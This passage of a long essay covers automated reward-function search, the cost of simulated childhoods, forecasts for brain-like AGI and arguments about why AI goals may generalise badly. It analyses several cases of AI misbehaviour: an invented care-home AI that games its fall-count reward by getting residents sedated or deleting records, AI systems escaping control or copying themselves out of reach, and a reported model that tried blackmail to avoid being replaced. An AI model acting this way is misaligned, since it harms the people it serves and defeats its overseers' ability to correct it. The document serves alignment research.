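In the second experiment, the food was in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life, so for the first 10,000 steps nothing the agent did could increase its fitness. The best of the 54,000 reward functions searched penalized hunger by 0.05 per step, or by only 0.01 while a box was half open. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes before there was any food, and began eating efficiently as soon as it appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point. An observer who saw only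 the first half of such a life might say the agent was curious or playing.

These searches were exhaustive, which was possible because the lives were so simple. Running each of the 3,240 reward functions for one life takes

3,240 × 75,000 = 243 million steps,

and the researchers ran many lives for each. But they had already decided that rewards could depend only on a few features, such as hunger and thirst. A search over every reward that a programmer might write would have to be more selective.

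### Rewards written by language models

*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search (2010)* describes a search over reward functions written as small programs. Genetic programming randomly changes and recombines pieces of code, then keeps the versions that work best. Agents learned more easily from rewards found this way than from the task's own reward. A language model can make better-informed changes because it has learned from human writing, for example, that a robot must reach a cabinet's handle before it can open the door.

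*Eureka (2023)* used GPT-4 to search for reward functions. The model read a robot simulator's code and a description of the task, then wrote several reward functions. Simulated robots trained under each one, and the model revised the most successful using a record of how each part of the reward had changed during training. The resulting rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on all the tasks in one collection and on 15 of 20 in another, which tested dexterity. Most correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, so the model was not just copying standard solutions.

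Newer systems make more use of earlier attempts. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises them as a tree and has the language model combine successful parts from different branches. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model three roles: proposing unusual rewards, cautiously repairing the best one, and combining good ones. It tests 16 candidates in each round and keeps the five best found so far.

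Chang and colleagues compared these methods on six simulated robot tasks, using the same language model for all of them. They scaled the scores so that 0 was the result of rewarding a robot only for completing the task and 1 was the result of the experts' reward:

score = (result − task-only result) / (expert result − task-only result)

| Method | Average score, six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
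|---|---|---|
| *Eureka* | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| *RF-Agent* | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| Chang and colleagues | 2.49 | 1.36 |

One task, opening a cabinet with a robot arm, inflates the averages. The experts' reward achieved a raw result of only 0.12 there, compared with 1.00 for the newest method, so that method scores about 8. On the other five tasks, the best automatic rewards beat the experts' by 36% on this scale. That is still a good result, since the experts had designed the simulated tasks themselves.

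The searches are slow because testing each reward requires training another robot. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, report that one test takes hours on tasks like these and a full search takes hundreds of hours. They also found that earlier methods waste most of their tests. In searches on seven tasks, 77% of 684 candidate rewards neither improved on the best reward so far nor helped the language model write a later one.

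Li and colleagues therefore let an AI agent look through the complete record, including the failures, and decide what to try next. With the same number of tests, on ten two-handed tasks its rewards led to a success rate 29.9% higher than the average of the earlier methods, and on running a power grid they led to a score almost three times as high. The agent could read the results but could not change them or run the tests itself. Otherwise, it might have found it easier to alter a score than to improve a reward.

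Other teams have extended the search beyond robot arms and hands. In *EvoNav (2026)*, a language model rewrites a simple starting reward for robot navigation. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models (2026)* searches for both the reward and what the agent should observe. This could matter for a brain-like learner, which would need detectors as well as rewards.

These results strengthen the case that rewards are easy to write once somebody has decided what the final behaviour should be. The outer loop already has a good measure of success, such as how fast a robot runs or whether it closed the door, and the language model only has to find a reward that helps the robot succeed. Nobody has a comparable measure for a human-like set of drives. The robots' lives are also very short compared with a childhood, and their reward functions usually stay the same throughout.

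### When each drive should switch on

A developmental schedule adds timing to the search. If the reward is a weighted sum of several drives, each weight can depend on age:

reward at age t = w₁(t) × curiosity + w₂(t) × approval + …

Marblestone's idea that the brain switches on different loss functions at different ages would make the search much larger. Ten signals that start one after another can start in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, before anyone chooses the ages. But an engineer could rule out many orders in advance, such as those that reward eye contact before the learner can find a face. The program could also avoid choosing ages by switching on each signal when the learner is ready for it, for instance by rewarding eye contact once the learner's errors in finding faces fall below some level.

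Byrnes's view of curiosity suggests a simpler schedule. If a system needs the drive only until it has learned that information is useful, the engineer could later reduce the drive's weight, w₁, to zero. Leaving the drive on might do little harm to the system's abilities, though the system could waste time on things like the shapes of clouds. In that case, getting the start of the schedule right would matter much more than getting the end right.

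The boxes experiment is evidence that early play can help even if the reward function never changes. Only the food supply changed halfway through life, and a single fixed reward was enough for agents to make good use of both halves. Part of the effect of a human developmental schedule might likewise come from the order in which a child meets new situations. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) instead tests a way to keep updating the rewards, because fixed ones can limit how well agents adapt to a changing environment.

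Engineers have had more success automating the order of tasks, an approach called an automated curriculum. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer* (2019), Rui Wang and colleagues described a program that invented obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It kept courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and moved a walker to a different course if the walker did well there. Some walkers learned to cross very difficult courses, while the same learning algorithm failed when it trained on those courses from the start. A good order of tasks therefore helped the walkers learn some skills that direct training had not taught, although a better algorithm might have learned them without it.

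Other tasks that seemed to need a schedule turned out not to. Jeffrey Elman reported in 1993 that a small network could learn an artificial grammar only if it started with simple sentences or a short memory. In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found that similar networks learned such grammars without either kind of help, and that starting with simple sentences could make them learn less well. Modern language models learn grammar from text in no particular order of difficulty.

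The wrong early experience can also do lasting damage. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained image-recognition networks first on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blurring went on too long, the networks never fully caught up, even with much more training. Animals deprived of normal vision early in life have similar trouble. A brain-like learner might have such critical periods too, particularly if its learning rates fall with age, as they seem to in some parts of the brain. But an engineer, unlike a parent, could raise the learning rate again or start over from a saved copy.

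Some parts of an animal's developmental schedule have little to do with learning. Nolfi and Floreano list disadvantages of learning for the young, including poor performance, delayed reproduction and permanent injuries. Bullinaria, in *Lifetime Learning as a Factor in Life History Evolution*, simulated the evolution of networks that had to learn simple classification tasks, and concluded that longer parental protection gave the young a clear advantage in learning. A machine in a simulator can fall off a cliff thousands of times without needing protection, so an engineer could leave out the parts of the schedule that exist only to keep a young animal alive.

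For most parts of the human developmental schedule, nobody knows whether they are essential or just save time. The difference may matter less for a machine that learns quickly and with little compute, since training it for ten times as long might still be practical. But if the engineer has to repeat a long training run for every candidate schedule, the search will take a great deal of time and compute.

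### What a thousand childhoods would cost

The cost of a childhood depends on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knows well. As an illustration, suppose that it takes 10¹⁵ operations per second to do what a brain does. Twenty years is about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, so growing up takes

10¹⁵ × 6 × 10⁸ = 6 × 10²³, or roughly 10²⁴ operations.

If judging one reward function takes a full childhood, judging a thousand takes 10²⁷ operations. Cannell's estimate for the human brain is ten times higher, which would bring the total to 10²⁸. Chance could also make a good reward look bad, so an engineer might want to raise several learners under each candidate. Chang and colleagues retested their final reward with five different random starts. Doing this for a thousand candidates would multiply the computation by five.

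A very large data centre might be able to do this. At 10²¹ useful operations per second, it would complete 10²⁷ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. However, testing a thousand drives in pairs would require 50 million trials, or 5 × 10³¹ operations, which would take the same data centre around 1,600 years. The search is practical only if the engineer starts with a short list of drives or has some way to make good guesses, such as a language model.

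Time is a separate limit, because the stages of a childhood have to happen in order. A machine that learned 100 times as fast as a child would still need 73 days to get through a 20-year childhood. Ten rounds of search, each using the results of the last, would take two years, however many computers ran in parallel. A simulated world could run at that speed, but a learner raised among real people would have to interact with them at their normal pace.

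Engineers have some shortcuts that evolution lacked. Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* describes an experiment in which Ackley and Littman let simulated individuals pass on what they had learned as well as what they had inherited. On difficult problems, with about a million individuals, this found solutions almost twice as good as ordinary evolution did. An engineer could similarly start each test with a learner that had already grown up, and change only its rewards. This would save most of the time and computation that a childhood takes, but it would show only how the new rewards affect an adult, and they might be useless for raising an infant.

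### What smaller tests would miss

The most obvious way to reduce the computation is to test rewards in small agents with short lives, as nearly all these experiments did. If the results carried over to larger learners, an engineer could do most of the search in small agents and run full childhoods only for the few best candidates. Testing the same candidates at several sizes would help to show whether their ranking stays the same.

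Short tests can fail completely, though. In the boxes experiment, every reward function had a fitness of zero for the first 10,000 steps. An engineer who stopped there to save time could not have told the best of the 54,000 from the worst. The same could happen with a drive whose benefits appear years later, such as a drive to play that eventually makes a child a better planner.

Testing rewards on small agents can also lead a search to select the wrong ones. A penalty for thirst helps an agent that learns slowly, but a better learner might do just as well without it. A reward based on bank balance can work well for an agent too simple to borrow money, but a more capable agent could earn the reward by borrowing, and the engineer would discover the problem only after giving it that reward.

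Social drives would be especially hard to test this way. If Byrnes is right, sympathy depends on Thought Assessors that respond to learned ideas about what other people feel. A small agent that never forms those ideas will behave much the same with or without the circuit for sympathy, so the outer loop won't select for that circuit.

### The missing score for social drives

Even with unlimited computing power, the outer loop needs something to measure. For the drives needed for competence, an engineer could use a broad set of tests and prefer the rewards that produce the most capable learners. A test of whether an agent cares about people is much harder to design. Human judges or a language model could rate each agent's behaviour, but the search would favour reward functions whose agents look kind to those judges. Byrnes sees the same weakness in training an agent on such ratings, and moving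 the ratings to the outer loop doesn't remove it. Moving them might help a little, since the agent would never receive the ratings as a reward, but a capable agent could still realise that someone was testing it.

Evolution produced human kindness without scoring for it, so an engineer might raise agents in groups and let cooperation emerge. Testing a thousand candidates with groups of 100 agents would take 10²⁹ operations instead of 10²⁷. The engineer would also have to choose whether to reward individual or group success. In *Out of Control*, Kelly reports that Ackley once edited the genes of his evolved creatures by hand so that they would exploit resources they had overlooked. The new creatures did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. Scoring the group might avoid that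 problem, but groups that compete for food could evolve loyalty to their own members and hostility to everyone else.

An engineer could instead compare the agents with real children, and score each reward function by how closely the agent trained on it matches the usual course of development, from following someone's gaze to comforting a friend. Psychologists have recorded much of this behaviour, so in this case human data would provide some evidence about the drives. But many reward functions might fit the same records. At the age of four, a child who shares toys out of sympathy can behave the same way as one who shares them to please a watching adult, and their behaviour may differ only when nobody is watching.

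## What each answer implies for when brain-like AGI arrives

An engineer who only wants a competent machine doesn't need a reward function for kindness, so brain-like AGI could arrive before anyone knows how to program human social drives. The date depends on which of the other parts takes longest to replace. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes divides the work into three jobs: working out how the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn, understanding enough about the hypothalamus and brainstem, and turning the results into fast, debugged and fully trained software.

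### If the learning algorithm is the main obstacle

If competence takes only curiosity and one or two other drives, and a learner can get its knowledge from experience and human data, a good researcher might finish the steering job in a few attempts. Byrnes expects the software job to add only a couple of years. Almost all the uncertainty about timing would then come from the learning algorithm, which Byrnes can imagine researchers working out within five years, within twenty, or in a hundred.

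Byrnes argues that most of the brain's complexity is in what it has learned, which nobody has to design, so he rejects the common view that this complexity puts brain-like AGI centuries away. A trained image network contains a huge variety of feature detectors, but the procedure that produced them is fairly simple. The cortex has about 180 distinguishable areas, but engineers could copy that layout from the neuroscience literature. They could also leave out some of the brain's structure, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and people can live independently and hold down a job without a cerebellum.

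In January 2026 Byrnes added an overall forecast to *Two subsystems*. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years (2031 to 2051), though it could come earlier or later than that. The range is based on his judgment. He considers the early dates possible because large language models hardly existed five years before GPT-4, and he takes the late dates seriously because a simple idea can go undiscovered for decades.

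The blogger Scott Alexander uses a cruder method in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last comparable breakthrough was a years ago, one common version of the rule gives

chance of waiting more than t years for the next = a / (a + t).

The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, dates from 2017, so a, the number of years since the advance, is 9. The chance of an equally important advance is then 25% within three years and 50% within nine. If AGI needs an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within sixteen.

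The estimate depends heavily on the choice of breakthrough. If the most recent breakthrough that brain-like AGI shares with today's models is the multi-layer networks of 1967, the same formula gives a 25% chance that it arrives within about 20 years. The formula also uses no information about the brain, but it does show that needing a new idea is not by itself a reason to expect a long wait.

### Whether progress would be sudden

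Byrnes wrote a companion essay to *Foom & Doom 2* about how quickly AI would advance once somebody had the right algorithm. He guesses that superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research, and no more than about two calendar years, after a brain-like system first does something impressive that language models can't.

A language model imitates human text, which makes it useful early but gives it no obvious way to go far beyond what people know. A brain-like learner has to develop its own understanding, as AlphaZero did with chess. Byrnes thinks any flaw serious enough to keep it from reaching superintelligence would probably have kept it from doing useful intellectual work at all. Once it could do such work, engineers could add neurons, run it faster, and make copies that share what they learn. If the engineers got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience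 papers, whose details would make more sense to someone who understood the main idea.

Byrnes also expects training to take little computation. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and he guesses that a brain-like AGI would need a thousandth of that, or 2 × 10²², perhaps on a single gaming graphics card. One commenter objected that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a card. Another commenter put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times Byrnes's figure, and estimated that this much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025. Many research groups could afford to experiment at the scale of a human brain even at that price.

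Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people usually build a bad version of a technology before a good one. He expects the first brain-like systems to waste a lot of computing power, run in huge data centres, and perhaps work with language models. Researchers would then spend years making them more efficient. He estimates that even in Go, going from skilled human play to far beyond the best player took 30 to 300 times as much computation. He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI.

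Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, so if the human brain relies on 20 separate innovations, engineers who had found a few of them might have a weak or very expensive AGI. Each of the others could take years to find. Someone else pointed out that copying is different from inventing. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but a person copying a finished engine piece by piece might have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

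Byrnes accepts that incomplete versions may work to some extent, but he doubts they would do anything language models can't, so hardly anyone would notice them. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what outsiders would see. A field could improve steadily for ten years in small demonstrations and still surprise outsiders.

The history of language models gives some evidence of how long the improvements would take. By one estimate, better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, which suggests a long series of discoveries. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing important innovations from small models. These explained less than a factor of 10, and they estimated from other research that the innovations they didn't test added less than another factor of 10. Together, these explain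 at most a factor of 100, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes draws on this work to attribute most of the remainder to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more as models grow. If transformers were 5 times as efficient as the older design in a small model and 50 times as efficient in a large one, a company that switched once and then just built larger models would appear to make another tenfold improvement without any new ideas.

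Byrnes concludes that researchers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after finding a good approach, which would make a sudden jump more likely. He calls this weak evidence and says he has no experience of training language models. Language models needed years of work on data and hardware to become as useful as they are, so their history supports his forecast only if a brain-like learner can do without most of that work, which he believes it can.

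### If competence needs many steering signals

A sudden jump to brain-like AGI is less likely if Marblestone is right that people learn quickly because evolution gave them many specialised training signals, each with its own timing. A team that had worked out how the cortex learns might then have a learner that was slow or good at only some things, and it would improve as the team added signals. The team could guess at the missing signals and test them, but running the learner through a full childhood for each test takes a lot of computation. The team could also look for the signals in real brains.

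In his interview with Patel, Marblestone proposes doing this with connectomes, which are maps of every neuron in a piece of brain and the connections between them. He wants maps of an entire mouse brain, a human Steering Subsystem, and the whole brains of several mammals with different social instincts. Researchers could then compare a mouse with a shrew or a small primate and see which steering circuits differ. They could also answer simpler questions that neuroscientists now investigate one experiment at a time, such as how many kinds of dopamine signal there are and whether the front of the cortex connects to hearing areas the same way it connects to visual areas.

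In 2024 researchers published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Mapping a mouse brain is a much larger job. Marblestone cites a report from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that estimated the first mouse brain map would cost several billion dollars. E11 Bio, a research organisation that he describes as his group's main effort in this field, is trying to reduce the cost to the low tens of millions.

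A human brain is about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's. At $10 million to $30 million per mouse brain, a whole human brain would cost

1,000 × $10–30 million = $10–30 billion.

The Steering Subsystem is less than a tenth of the brain's volume, so mapping it alone should cost less than $1–3 billion. This fits Marblestone's estimate that a focused effort could make real progress for hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars. He hopes prices will fall as they did for DNA sequencing. The first human genome cost about $3 billion, and a new method then made the process roughly a million times cheaper within a decade.

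E11 hopes to reduce costs by using light instead of electron beams. The standard method cuts brain tissue into extremely thin slices and images them with an electron microscope, which shows the outlines of cells but few of their molecules. Light does less damage, so researchers can wash the same tissue and image it again to identify the molecules at each connection. The resulting map would show each neuron's cell type and connections. It would not directly show how strong the connections are or what the neurons do, so researchers would also have to record activity in living brains and learn to predict it from the wiring.

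Patel doubted that a map would explain much. He said researchers can already read every weight in a language model but still can't explain why it is intelligent. Marblestone replied that a map would rule out many theories about the brain's architecture, learning rules and training signals. He wants to understand those, not trace how a brain represents the Golden Gate Bridge. His answer seems stronger for the hypothalamus and brainstem than for the cortex, because more of their wiring should be the same in every individual.

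Marblestone thinks this could be done in about ten years, but only with "a really big push". E11 has so far relied on philanthropy. The US National Science Foundation has invited proposals for laboratories that might do such work, and Marblestone has heard rumours of new companies. If the push began now, the maps might be ready in the late 2030s, but researchers would still have to interpret them and train a machine. Researchers could work on the cortex at the same time, perhaps with help from the maps, so waiting for the maps would delay AGI only if somebody solved the cortex first.

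His own guess for when AI transforms the world is also around ten years, though he doesn't hold it strongly. He concedes that if it happens within two or three years, the maps will come too late to make much difference.

### If innate knowledge has to be rebuilt

The longest forecasts assume that a machine needs the knowledge evolution put into the genome and can't get it from human data, so an engineer would have to search for it as evolution did. In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation this search would take. Her aim was to forecast when people could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated the computation required by comparing it with several quantities from biology.

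Cotra's evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ operations. Her genome anchor assumes a more efficient search, for a machine that computes as much as a human brain but has only as many adjustable parameters as the genome has bytes, about 750 million. As Epoch AI explains in a summary of the report, each piece of training data takes years to collect, because the search can't change the genome until the outcome of a life is known. Her middle estimate for this anchor was about 3 × 10³³ operations. At 10²⁴ operations per childhood, that would be enough for 3 billion childhoods, or four for every byte.

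She also allowed for better algorithms, which could eventually reduce the genome anchor about 1,000-fold and the evolution anchor about 100,000-fold. The table shows how long each search would take in a very large data centre that performs 10²¹ useful operations per second.

| Search | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand childhoods, to test rewards | 10²⁷ | 12 days |
| Genome anchor, best future algorithms | 3 × 10³⁰ | 95 years |
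| Genome anchor, 2020 algorithms | 3 × 10³³ | 95,000 years |
| Evolution anchor, best future algorithms | 10³⁶ | 32 million years |
| Evolution anchor, 2020 algorithms | 10⁴¹ | 3 trillion years |

A hundred such data centres could finish the version of the genome search that needs the least compute in about a year. Rerunning evolution would remain infeasible for a very long time.

Most of Cotra's forecast did not depend on these two anchors. She gave 65% of the weight to three estimates based on training neural networks about as powerful as a brain, and 25% to the genome, evolution and single-lifetime anchors combined. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was far too low. Overall, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten.

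Some readers used the evolution anchor as an upper limit, reasoning that a search as large as evolution's should surely succeed. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects reasons to doubt this. The figure of 10⁴¹ covers animals' brains but not their environment, which a computer would also have to simulate. Ege Erdil, one of the critics, used thermodynamics to estimate the total at 10⁴⁵, and simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules might take 10⁶⁰. Evolution may also have been lucky on Earth, since only planets where it produced intelligence have anyone to make the estimate. Correcting for this could raise the estimate by as much as six orders of magnitude.

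Other critics thought the anchor deserved less attention. Marius Hobbhahn would reduce its weight to 3%, because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praised Cotra for foreseeing how much AI would gain from scale, but said a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. It put most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

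Hobbhahn's objection seems the most important, because engineers have better options than blind mutation. Human data already supplies much of the knowledge, and engineers may be able to write some of the rest by hand. Marblestone mentions a project based on the work of the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, who wants to build vision systems with the built-in assumption that objects have surfaces and can block one another from view. He also describes training a network to predict a person's brain activity as well as the right answer. When shown a cat, it would have to output both the word "cat" and the pattern of activity that a cat produces in a human brain, which might teach it to organise what it sees as people do. The obstacle is collecting the recordings, and he says developers would already be training networks this way if every phone were also a brain scanner.

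The full amount of computation evolution used would therefore matter only for knowledge that engineers can't borrow, write or copy. Skilled movement and touch are the most likely examples, and general intelligence may not need much of either.

### What language models change

All these forecasts concern brain-like AGI, but by December 2026 language models had advanced greatly without anything like a hypothalamus. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2025, Greenblatt roughly estimated a 65% chance that AGI, if it arrives before 2035, will come mainly from scaling up such models. Marblestone has no strong view that they can't reach AGI. He says he would be more confident in his ideas if the most capable systems resembled AlphaZero, which seems to him more like a brain.

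Byrnes still expects a different kind of AI to be necessary. In June 2026 he withdrew his earlier suggestion that language models would "plateau". He now compares them to chess engines, which keep getting better at chess but will never take over the world. On this view, language models could keep improving for years and still lack some very important abilities. This is harder to test than the claim that they would plateau, because steady progress counts against it only if the models gain those abilities.

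Even if he is right, language models might speed up the search for their replacement. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a forum post, predicts that they will, and gives a range of 2 to 10 years. Alexander similarly argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a new approach could start with the enormous data centres companies have already built. He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the next approach could skip much of that.

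Byrnes expects language models to help the way a good programming library does, but always to be worse than people at inventing a new kind of AI. Evidence since he first wrote this in 2025 counts against him. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. Doing part of that research is more than a programming library can do, though it is not the same as inventing a new kind of learning algorithm.

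Automated researchers would probably speed up some routes more than others. They could propose learning algorithms and test them on small problems within hours, so they might help most if the algorithm is the main obstacle. They could also analyse brain maps, but someone would still have to prepare and image the tissue. Computing power would limit a search on evolution's scale, unless AI could guess well enough to skip most of the trials. Automated research may therefore speed up building a working cortex more than understanding the human social drives.

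## How mistakes in rewards and knowledge show, and what that means for safety

If engineers work out how the cortex learns before anyone understands the social drives, the first brain-like AGI will run on a reward function with large gaps. Its developers may not notice the gaps. They can see when a system lacks knowledge because it fails at a task, but a system with the wrong reward can perform very well until it is capable enough to earn that reward in ways nobody intended.

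### One system with both mistakes

Imagine an AI that watches over a care home at night. It can switch on lights, call nurses and send messages. Its reward each month is minus the number of falls the home records that month. Before the AI arrives, the residents fall 40 times a month.

The AI doesn't know that a common blood-pressure pill makes people dizzy when they stand up. Residents who take the pill keep falling after most other residents have stopped, and the AI loses a point for every fall. It will probably learn to watch these residents more closely, even if it never finds out why they fall. The staff can also see the problem and could give the AI a pharmacology textbook.

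The reward is also wrong, because the home wants its residents to be well and the reward counts only recorded falls. The table shows some plans the AI might consider, with invented results:

| Plan | Actual falls | Recorded falls | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 40 | −40 |
| Light the way to the bathroom | 25 | 25 | −25 |
| Also call a nurse when anyone gets up | 15 | 15 | −15 |
| Persuade the doctor to sedate everyone | 5 | 5 | −5 |
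| Delete falls from the records | 40 | 0 | 0 |

A simple AI might think only of the lights and the nurse. Falls would drop from 40 to 15, and nobody could tell from the results that the reward was wrong. A more capable AI could write a letter persuading the doctor to prescribe sedatives, or learn to edit the records. Its score would improve while the residents lay drugged in bed or fell as often as ever. It would have learned about sedatives from the same textbook that taught it about the blood-pressure pill, so correcting its knowledge could make the mistake in its reward more harmful.

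Some mistakes don't follow this pattern. If the AI wrongly believes the lift is safe to use in a fire, people may not find out until there is a fire. If a programmer rewards falls instead of penalising them, the staff will notice within days. The hardest mistakes to notice are in rewards that have matched what people want in every situation the system has met so far.

### Why the world corrects beliefs more than goals

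Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a general version of this argument in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that when a system has a wrong belief, its predictions fail, and training can use the failures to correct it. Training can't correct a goal this way if the goal agrees with the developers' wishes in every test but differs from them elsewhere. He concludes that once a system can handle situations unlike its training, its abilities will carry over better than its good behaviour. *A central AI alignment problem* calls this one of the main technical difficulties that any safety plan has to deal with.

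Better understanding would not solve the problem. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the main obstacle isn't an AI's confusion about what its supervisors want. A very capable care-home AI would know that nobody wanted it to delete records, but it would delete them anyway because its reward had trained it to care about the records.

Developers choose what training penalises, so they can penalise bad behaviour as heavily as bad predictions, but only in the situations they include and only when they detect the misbehaviour. People have to supply those corrections, whereas a system can go on correcting its beliefs from what it observes after training ends. It also has its own reasons to correct false beliefs, since they interfere with almost any goal, but these give it no reason to drop a goal that its developers dislike.

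Yudkowsky's main example is natural selection, which favoured people who left descendants but produced people who use contraception. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* finds this analogy weak because most people still want children, and want their own rather than a genetically superior donor's. The essay adds that current AI systems already follow instructions in situations far from those they were trained on. But wanting two children is far from wanting as many descendants as possible, so the analogy is reassuring only if an AI's goals can be that far off without doing much harm.

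Even a correct reward function doesn't guarantee the right goals, because the agent's learned value function may be wrong about a plan until the agent has tried it. Byrnes points out in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that for some plans the correction comes too late. For example, if the agent has already copied itself to computers its developers can't reach, a low reward won't undo the copying.

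### Competence first, concern for people later

Byrnes's argument that brain-like AGI will be dangerous by default relies on mistakes in rewards staying hidden. As he sets it out in *Two subsystems* and later essays, it has roughly these steps:

1. A system can be generally intelligent without social drives.
2. Developers will first build what competence requires, and will add rewards that are easy to write, such as a bank balance.
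3. Learning about people does not by itself make a system care about them.
4. So, unless someone finds a way to prevent it, the first capable brain-like systems will not care about people.

Byrnes expects such systems to try to escape human control once they can, since almost any long-term goal is easier to reach if nobody can interfere. In the interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira gives Byrnes's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 90%.

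To explain why learning about people isn't enough to make someone care about them, Byrnes describes a man, Ahmed, queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social drives can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queuing is a way to get it. That is useful if the observer likes ice cream, but it is no reason to want Ahmed to have any. Hunters and soldiers also think about the minds of those they are about to kill. Most people also react to Ahmed in other ways, such as feeling sorry for him if he looks sad. Byrnes thinks these reactions are so familiar that people mistake them for a natural result of understanding others.

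A habit of cooperation may not be a substitute for caring. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that an agent that cooperates in the 95% of situations where cooperating benefits it won't necessarily do so in the other 5%. This argument is most convincing for an agent that can tell the two kinds of situation apart. A less capable agent might go on cooperating out of habit.

Byrnes bases his prediction about developers on how they behave now. He says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have only a few paragraphs about what the reward function should be. By his account, Jeff Hawkins argues that the cortex has no goals of its own, any more than a map on a table does, so copying it poses little danger. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. A finished AGI will also need something to steer it, and Hawkins says little about how to design that.

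LeCun is more confident in developers. In an exchange reproduced in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, he said that AI systems would have to be specifically designed to want to dominate people, and that "we will obviously design them to not do so". The post objects that he seems to dismiss the possibility of the design failing. Nobody designed the care-home AI to falsify records, for example.

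Developers sometimes put safety ahead of a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, though in that case tests had revealed the problem. Byrnes's prediction doesn't depend on developers being careless, because he thinks even those who want to make a brain-like AGI care about people don't know what code to write.

### What sociopaths show about competence

Byrnes's main evidence that intelligence doesn't need social drives is high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he says he has known very well. They understood language, science and themselves, and could carry out elaborate plans. He thinks people would call an AI with these abilities an AGI without hesitation. Such people can also answer questions about justice or honour correctly, but the answers don't motivate them. He cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, in which someone who had taught empathy to psychopaths concluded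 that the class had become a "finishing school" where they learned to fake it. Byrnes says that appeals to self-interest, especially the wish to stay out of prison, have worked better on the most destructive cases.

This evidence is limited, partly because it comes from a few acquaintances. The label "high-functioning" also excludes anyone whose unusual drives kept them from doing well. The cases can therefore show that such a mind is possible, but not how often a lack of social drives hinders learning.

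Sociopaths also grew up among other people, and most of those who raised and taught them had ordinary social drives. A machine could have human teachers and books too, so this doesn't rule out a competent machine without such drives. But Byrnes's standard for general intelligence includes what people have achieved together, such as inventing language and science from nothing, and sociopaths have never had to do that without people who have ordinary social drives. A society of machines might cooperate for other reasons, for instance because they were copies with the same goal, but human sociopaths are not evidence that it would.

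Sociopaths do have some social drives. Byrnes notes that they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys, and that interest may have helped them learn to speak and to understand others. He also allows that a machine might need an inborn tendency to pay attention to people, so the drives needed for competence are not sharply separate from the social ones.

Byrnes also says that people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and SM, the woman with no amygdala, have social drives that differ greatly from one another's, yet all have general intelligence. He doesn't claim that they are indifferent to others. However, these cases don't show that a mind could do without all the social drives at once, since the remaining drives might compensate when one is missing. SM is also a doubtful example because, in Byrnes's theory, the amygdala contains learned predictors that connect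 concepts to inborn reactions, so she may have lost some of those connections while keeping the drives themselves.

The sociopaths are better evidence for the narrower claim that people can be intelligent with little sympathy or guilt, and Byrnes's safety argument depends only on that claim. Even if a machine had to be interested in people to become intelligent, it might still not care what happens to them.

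### Today's assistants as a counterexample

AI assistants based on language models are the most general AI systems anyone has built, and they are mostly polite and helpful. They do sometimes misbehave. ABC 17 News reported that one model tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair to avoid being replaced. But developers did not first build a ruthless machine and then try to make it kind, and the assistants' usual behaviour is evidence that an AI system can become competent and well-mannered at the same time.

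Byrnes agrees about language models. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he adds that most people want approval, so models that imitate people also act, to some extent, as if they want it. He expects this to stop working when AI has to go far beyond what people have written.

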